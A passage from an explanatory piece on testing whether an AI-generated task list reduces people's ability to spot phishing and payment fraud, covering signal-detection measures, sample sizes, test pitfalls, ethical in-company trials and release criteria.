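Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. With invented results for an inbox and three different lists:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
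| List A | 45% | 5% | 1.52 | 0.89 |
| List B | 45% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| List C | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 |

Lists A and B have the same hit rate but different problems. People using List A tell good messages from bad as well as inbox readers do, but they flag less, and a reminder to check might fix that. People using List B have lost about half their ability to tell the difference. A reminder would only make them flag more of everything, so they need the cues back. List C has the best hit rate, but its users are slightly worse than inbox readers at telling good messages from bad, and they delay three in ten genuine messages.

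In Bono's data, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine emails it had cleared, while analysts without AI flagged 35% of the equivalent emails. A rough calculation from the group averages gives a sensitivity of 1.34 without the agent and 1.18 with it, while the bias moved from −0.28 to 0.49. So the false clearance seems to have made analysts much more trusting but only slightly less able to discriminate, which makes sense if they could still see every cue. A task list removes the cues, so it could lower sensitivity as well.

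A change in bias is still worth fixing. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) concluded that reducing response bias had a greater net benefit against phishing than increasing sensitivity.

### How many people the test needs

Suppose that 60% of people with the original messages flag the bad one, and that the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 45%. The 60% is a guess, though more than half of the participants recognised the phishing in Aalto's simulated office. The usual standards are 5% significance (a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none) and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size). With one bad message per person, the number needed in each group is:

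n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 173

The 0.525 is the average of the two hit rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the z values for 5% significance and 80% power. Four groups of 173 make 692 people. If the researchers compare all three lists with the inbox and tighten the significance level to allow for three comparisons, they need about 231 per group. Smaller effects are much more expensive to find:

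| Fall in the hit rate | People per group |
|---|---|
| 60% to 45% | 173 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,534 |

A vendor could easily misuse a test of this size. Even if both groups caught exactly 60%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so "no significant difference" wouldn't rule out that the list makes people miss one in six of the problems they would otherwise catch. Showing that a list is no more than 10 points worse takes about 377 people per group, assuming it is actually no worse.

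### Ways the test could mislead

Bad messages are far more common in the test than in real life, and people are worse at spotting things that are rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants 300 email interactions in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of them. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox, because the more attacks a filter removes, the more likely people are to miss the ones that remain. The sample was small (33 students, according to Kaspersky), and at 1% each person saw only three attacks.

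Three bad messages in 60 is 5%, which is more than people would see in an ordinary week, so every group would probably catch a smaller share in practice. Rarity might also change the gap between the groups, though the direction is hard to guess. Inbox readers could become less alert and do no better than list readers, or list readers could stop opening anything. The researchers can check by giving some extra participants a single bad message among the 60. Simply telling participants that fraud is rare is unlikely to work as a substitute, since telling people the share of phishing made little difference in the experiments by Canfield et al.

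Role-play is another problem, because participants have nothing at stake, while Sam's employer could lose 8,400 euros. *Replication* (Canfield et al., 2017), a later paper by the same group, found that scores on a phishing detection task were unrelated to real security outcomes, such as malicious software on people's computers. Malicious software has many causes, so this may be an unfair test of the task. Hakim et al. (2020) found that phishing emails that had worked better in the real world also deceived more people in the laboratory. That result supports using laboratory studies to compare messages more than to predict what one person will do.

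Payment can give participants some stake in the work. Bono's analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email. That suits analysts, but here it would reveal the purpose of the test. Participants could instead earn a bonus for finished work and lose some of it for serious errors and for needless questions. They may also care more than expected. In Aalto's simulated office, people who clicked feared losing face in front of colleagues, even though they knew the work was part of a study.

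People may take extra care with a new list, so the researchers could bring some participants back for several short sessions and plant nothing until the last one.

The test messages can also be too easy. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group made people more suspicious than personalised ones written by a language model. *What makes phishing emails hard for humans to detect?* reports that people were least accurate on the phishing emails that most resembled genuine ones. If the test uses old samples, nearly everyone in every group could catch everything. The researchers should write a dozen or so versions of each bad message, rate them on the NIST Phish Scale, try them on people using an ordinary inbox, and keep those that roughly 40% to 80% of them catch. Rotating the versions also keeps the result from depending on one email.

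### A version in real inboxes

A company can run a simpler comparison on its own staff by giving half of them the list it plans to release and leaving the other half with the ordinary inbox. Some weeks ahead, employees agree to a study of inbox tools that may include test messages, but they aren't told when any would arrive or what kind they would be. Carrier Management (2025) describes similar consent in a test by Reuters and the researcher Fred Heiding, in which 108 older Americans agreed to receive phishing emails written by chatbots. About 11% clicked, and nobody took any money or bank details from them.

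The planted messages must be harmless even if someone acts on them. The "new account" should belong to the company, the payment system should hold any transfer to it, and no requested file should leave the company. Any supplier named in a message should have given permission. Within a day or so, the researchers explain the test privately to everyone who received a message. Managers see only group totals. Aalto University points out that simulated phishing can cause shame and fear, and Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues note in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?* that organisations depend on their employees' long-term cooperation for security.

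Fewer people flag things in real inboxes, so this version needs a bigger sample. Jacobs and colleagues found a reporting rate of 16.81% at Walmart. Detecting a fall of a quarter from that rate, proportionally the same as a fall from 60% to 45%, takes about 1,100 people per group. Coworkers also warn each other, so it is safer to assign whole teams to one group or the other, which raises the number further.

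### Results that should stop a release

The team should write down its limits before it sees any data, and it can reasonably base them on money. Suppose a department handles 2,000 payment requests a month, and 1 in 200 is a fraudulent request for 8,400 euros. If the list raises the share of frauds that staff pay by 10 percentage points, the company loses another 8,400 euros a month. With staff time at 25 euros an hour, the list would have to save 336 hours a month to make up for that, or about ten minutes per request, which few lists could do.

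Some results should stop the release or change what the company releases:

- The margin of error for harmful actions includes a rise above the limit. The list has failed to show that it is safe, even if the difference isn't significant.
- Sensitivity is clearly lower than with the original messages. The list needs more of the cues back, even if its warnings keep the hit rate up.
- Sensitivity holds but people flag less. The team can try reminders or better warnings and then test again.
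- People catch more phishing but fewer mistakes or misdirected requests. Payments and requests for files should stay off the list until the user has opened the original.
- The plain list fails and the list with sources passes. The company should release the list with sources, without a setting that hides them.

Companies sometimes withdraw an AI feature over a much smaller problem. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised safety trial at Meta of a tool that suggested fixes during code review. Reviewers spent 5.5% longer on each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the AI's suggestion as well. Meta rolled the tool back, hid the suggestions from reviewers unless they chose to look, and ran another trial, which found no slowdown.
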